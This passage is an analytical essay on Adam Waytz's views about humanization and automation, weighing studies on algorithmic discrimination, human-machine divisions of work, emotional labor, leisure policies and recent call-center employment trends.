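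Either way, these findings count against the simple claim that automation erodes people's regard for each other. The effect may depend on whether people see machines as fellow workers, rivals or another species, and employers and politicians have some influence over which view people take.

### Are humans more to be feared than AI?

In a 2023 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Moran Cerf and Waytz argued that humans are more to be feared than AI. This may look like a change of mind for Waytz, who had recently written in praise of human beings and warned about automation.

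It mostly fits the book. Three of the book's four trends concern how people treat one another, and Waytz had studied dehumanization in conflicts for years, so he never thought humans were harmless. He had also distanced himself from Turkle's pessimism a year before the book came out. In his later interview in The Singularity Discussion Series, he applies to AI the book's advice to look for the person behind the machine.

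Saying that people should fear humans more than AI shifts the emphasis, because it suggests that the danger lies in what someone chooses to do with a machine. On the train, people overlook each other without anyone choosing anything bad. Blaming the users of technology doesn't help much with that, because each of them is behaving reasonably. The comparison with AI could also go out of date as AI systems become more capable of doing harm by themselves. The book's argument doesn't depend on the comparison, since ticket machines can make transit workers easy to forget whether or not AI is dangerous.

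## How the book would divide work between people and machines

Waytz asks employers to think harder about which tasks they automate, not to stop automating. On The Insightful Leader he gave three rules for human-machine partnerships: people should keep moral judgment, machines should take the routine work, and machines should also take some of the emotional labor. The third rule is surprising because his book is about the value of human presence.

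### Moral judgment

Waytz's main example of why machines need human judgment is Amazon's same-day delivery service. Amazon used an algorithm to choose which ZIP codes would get the service, based on factors such as where its shipping centers and Prime subscribers were. The data didn't include race, but in 2016 Bloomberg found that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available (MIT Technology Review, 2016). Amazon then promised to include the neighborhoods it had left out. Waytz concludes that a company needs someone to ask whether its algorithm is discriminating against anybody.

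The example supports Waytz, but the people who raised the moral question, including the reporters who discovered the pattern, didn't work on the algorithm. The Verge's *Amazon same day delivery racial bias pledge* reports that the Congressional Black Caucus passed on Amazon's statement that it would soon serve every ZIP code in all 27 cities. Before the story came out, Amazon's own staff either hadn't noticed who was left out or hadn't minded. A human reviewer is therefore not much of a safeguard unless someone has told the reviewer what to look for and outsiders can check the result.

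Waytz also argues that people prefer humans to make moral decisions. Bigman (2018) connected this preference to the idea that morality requires a full human mind. Waytz adds that people distrust anyone who settles moral questions purely by weighing costs and benefits, as machines seem to do.

In eight studies, published as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, including Waytz, found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, even though they don't want machines as judges. In one study, 770 participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because whoever screened the applications gave women lower ratings. Some read that a personnel specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged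 73 at the specialist and 61 at the algorithm.

Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced (59 versus 75), and this accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The first 240 participants showed no clear difference, so the researchers added more participants, a practice that can make a chance result look real. But five more studies, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, found the same effect.

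These results strengthen the case for human oversight but also show why companies might avoid it. If the public is slower to get angry at an algorithm, there is less pressure to correct the harm, so someone inside the company needs to look for it. Participants were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Waytz presents human judgment as good for business because it earns customers' trust, but a company that mainly fears scandal has a reason to let the algorithm decide. Outrage was higher when participants learned that male programmers at a company with a reputation for sexism had written the algorithm, so pointing out the people behind the machine may help.

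Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported conflicting evidence in a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies, 1,252 people saw algorithms as more sexist than humans who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories can't explain the conflict. More studies support the finding of lower outrage, but the result may depend on details of the story or on what people have recently heard about AI.

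### Routine work

Waytz would have machines do the dull work and people handle the exceptions. His example is AI2, a system for detecting cyberattacks. Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, in *AI2* (2016), tested it on three months of records from a large online platform, totaling 3.6 billion lines. Each day the system computes 24 measures of every user's behavior and picks out the most unusual cases. Unusual behavior is often innocent, so a security analyst labels each case on a short list as an attack or as normal. The system learns from these labels to choose a better list the next time.

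By the twelfth week, with analysts checking 200 cases a day, AI2 caught 86.8 percent of attacks. A system that only looked for unusual behavior, without learning from analysts, caught 7.9 percent. Even with 1,000 cases checked a day, that system caught 73.7 percent. Its rate of false positives (harmless events that it flagged as attacks) was then above 22 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for AI2. The slides for Waytz's talk on humans and machines give the reduction in false positives as 5 percent, probably a slip for the paper's fivefold reduction, which is a cut of 80 percent.

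The paper shows that people made the machine better. Waytz also believes this arrangement makes work better for people, which Veeramachaneni and colleagues didn't measure. Judging 200 suspicious cases a day is surely more interesting than reading millions of records, but it could become tedious too.

The division may also not last. Each time analysts correct the system, they teach it to do a little more of their job, and its designers wanted predictions "as intelligent as those deduced by human analysts". Attackers keep inventing new methods, so some unfamiliar cases should remain for people. But this year's exception may be routine the next, so an employer who follows Waytz's rule would have to keep changing which tasks go to people.

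### Emotional labor

Waytz advises giving machines some emotional labor because dealing with other people's feelings is a strain. People who call a bank, for example, often have to answer a string of security questions, get annoyed, and take it out on the employee. Some companies now use software that recognizes callers by their voice. According to Waytz's slides, this shortened calls to a European bank by 15 seconds, and 93 percent of clients rated the system nine out of ten. An Australian organization that receives 9 million calls a year cut its average call by 40 seconds, or about 100,000 hours a year in total.

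Waytz's other example is Pepper, a short humanoid robot that reads faces and responds to emotions. In hospitals, Pepper gives directions and answers questions about parking, so doctors and nurses can save their emotional energy for patients.

Voice identification removes annoying security questions, but Pepper takes over a conversation in which a frightened visitor who asks where to park may also want a kind word. The figures for voice identification measure time and customer satisfaction, so they don't show whether employees felt less exhausted.

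Waytz's own experiments suggest that people would resist giving machines much more of this work. In *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (2014), Waytz and Michael Norton studied attitudes to "botsourcing", the replacement of human workers with robots. They recruited all their participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

In the first experiment, 103 workers rated how comfortable they would be if robots took over their "thinking" tasks and their "feeling" tasks. On a seven-point scale, comfort averaged 3.17 for thinking and 2.57 for feeling. Another 266 workers rated only one of the two kinds of task, with similar results (2.39 for thinking and 1.75 for feeling). The third experiment described the same job in different ways, so that a heart surgeon's work, for example, seemed emotional to some participants and analytical to others. People were more comfortable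 with a robot doing the job when the description stressed thinking (4.01) than when it stressed feeling (3.34). Employers could exploit this by describing a job as analytical shortly before automating it.

Waytz and Norton then varied the robots' appearance. They showed 153 people a robot with a baby face and wide eyes and another with more mature, masculine features. When asked which they would rather see replace a therapist, social worker or preschool teacher, 59 percent chose the baby-faced one. Of 167 people shown a different pair, 86 percent chose the more emotional-looking robot for such jobs, although 57 percent also found it creepier.

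Waytz goes too far in his slides when he cites this research as a remedy for distrust of robots. Participants had to pick one of two robots and couldn't choose to keep the human, so someone who hates the idea of a robot therapist may still prefer a friendly-looking one.

The last set of experiments concerned foreign workers rather than robots. American participants rated Chinese people as more robotic than Australians (4.05 against 1.74 on a seven-point scale), and preferred to send thinking jobs to China and feeling jobs to Australia. They made the same distinction between Germans and Spaniards, and between the English and the Irish. This is dehumanization in Waytz's broad sense. It also suggests a risk that if machines are given thinking work and humans feeling work, people who do analytical work may come to seem a little like machines.

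The experiments fit the advice on emotional labor if one thinks of tasks instead of whole jobs. A bank employee who no longer has to ask security questions still has a job, and probably a more pleasant one. But Waytz also suggests, in IndustryWeek's *Creating a Human-Friendly Workplace in an Age of Automation*, using machines to help frustrated customers who call for technical assistance. That is much closer to the work participants wanted humans to do. An angry or worried caller may also get less comfort from a machine, since people find the same sympathetic words less empathic when they think an AI wrote them.

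Kim and McGill's donation experiment suggests that making the machine seem more emotional could also make people less generous toward the staff it is meant to relieve. It therefore seems safer to automate the tasks that frustrate customers, as voice identification does, than to build a machine that consoles them.

### Sociability, variability and leisure

Waytz wants the remaining human jobs to draw on sociability and variability. The online shoe shop Zappos, for example, gives its customer service staff no scripts and tells them to handle each call as well as they can. Waytz says this makes them feel more empowered and has earned the company a reputation for good service. He also recommends showing workers whom their work helps, because people who have a beneficiary in mind "feel more purpose and they work harder". Some companies do this by introducing employees to customers, and others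 by paying part of a bonus to a charity the employee chooses.

In *Leisure Is Our Killer App*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Waytz warns that workers who concentrate on the human strengths of sociability and variability can still burn out. He mentions the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which trained pharmacists and beauty consultants in empathy so that they could help cancer patients with hair loss, dry skin and fatigue. Someone who does this valuable work all day will need a rest from dealing with other people's troubles.

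Waytz therefore wants employers to protect leisure, and he doubts that encouragement is enough. *Want employees to be more engaged?* (Waytz, 2019), an excerpt from the book, reports his students' experience that people with unlimited vacation often take less time off, partly because they compete to seem hardworking. He prefers firmer arrangements. The technology company FullContact pays employees $7,500 to go on vacation, but they must return all of it if they open a single work email. The carmaker Daimler offers a program that deletes emails received during an employee's vacation and tells senders whom to contact instead.

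Soon after FullContact introduced its policy, employees took more time off and fewer quit. Without a similar company for comparison, it is hard to know how much the policy contributed. Few employers could afford to copy it, but Daimler's program is cheaper and removes the pile of unread messages that makes people dread coming back.

Waytz gives two reasons for leisure that are in tension. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article presents a wandering mind as an advantage in "the battle for jobs", which makes rest a way to compete with machines. But he also told IndustryWeek that people will be better off the less they judge human worth in economic terms. Someone who rests to stay employable still judges leisure by its value for work. Only the second reason would hold if machines became better than people at everything employers pay for.

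### Customer service since 2019

Waytz's division of labor depends on what machines can't do. In 2019 he said that robots had "not caught up with us yet" on social intelligence and empathy, and that people could go off script and deal with unusual cases. Studies by economists, cited in his slides, give him some support. In them, routine jobs were most at risk from automation, and jobs that involve social skills were less at risk.

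Waytz was wise to include the word "yet". He thought Zappos was right to drop scripts because chatbots could follow them, but chatbots no longer need scripts either. They can also write replies that people find highly empathic, even when those people know a chatbot wrote them. Many customers may still prefer to talk to a person, but that no longer implies that chatbots lack the skill.

Customer service is a good test of the premise because it requires both sociability and variability, and companies have a lot to gain from automating it. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced its 700-person customer service department with AI in 2023. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that Klarna saved money but got mixed results. It predicts that companies will still need people, perhaps with more training, for the hardest problems, which is the division of work Waytz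 recommended. But Klarna began with the chatbots of 2023, so its difficulties are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen from a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. That timing makes AI a plausible cause but doesn't rule out others.

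The Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, shows no such decline. Contact centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports an industry association's view that AI has helped. The association has an interest in saying so, but Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped workers solve 15 percent more customer problems per hour. Less experienced workers gained the most.

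Both sets of figures can be right. Worldwide employment can fall while one country gains, especially if companies in rich countries move work abroad. AI may encourage this. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. The Philippine total also includes services other than call centers. And as Punongbayan notes, growth doesn't rule out that AI has displaced workers, because the industry might have hired even more people without AI.

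A worldwide fall of 5.3 percent in almost three years is modest, so companies still want people for this work. But this is weak evidence that machines lack social intelligence. Companies may keep their staff because they don't trust AI with refunds, because customers like talking to people, or because reorganizing a large business takes years.

The effect on beginners may be a worse problem for Waytz's rules. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces people's work rather than helping them do it. A later Stanford study, which Punongbayan describes, attributes the gap mostly to weaker hiring, though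 the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

Many people learn a job by doing its routine work. A new call center employee starts with forgotten passwords and late parcels, and handles unusual problems later. If machines answer all the easy calls, companies will have fewer people who can handle the hard ones. The advice to automate dull work doesn't account for this. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships, and the productivity study suggests that AI could help by making beginners competent sooner. Both remedies require companies to hire beginners when a machine could do their first year's work more cheaply.

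According to Kellogg Insight, Monica Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki found that people who see automation as a threat put more emphasis on creativity in their résumés and careers. This resembles Waytz's advice to build on variability, but it will protect workers only if employers believe that people are more creative than machines and are willing to pay for that extra creativity. Claiming to be creative on a résumé also helps much less if every other applicant does the same.
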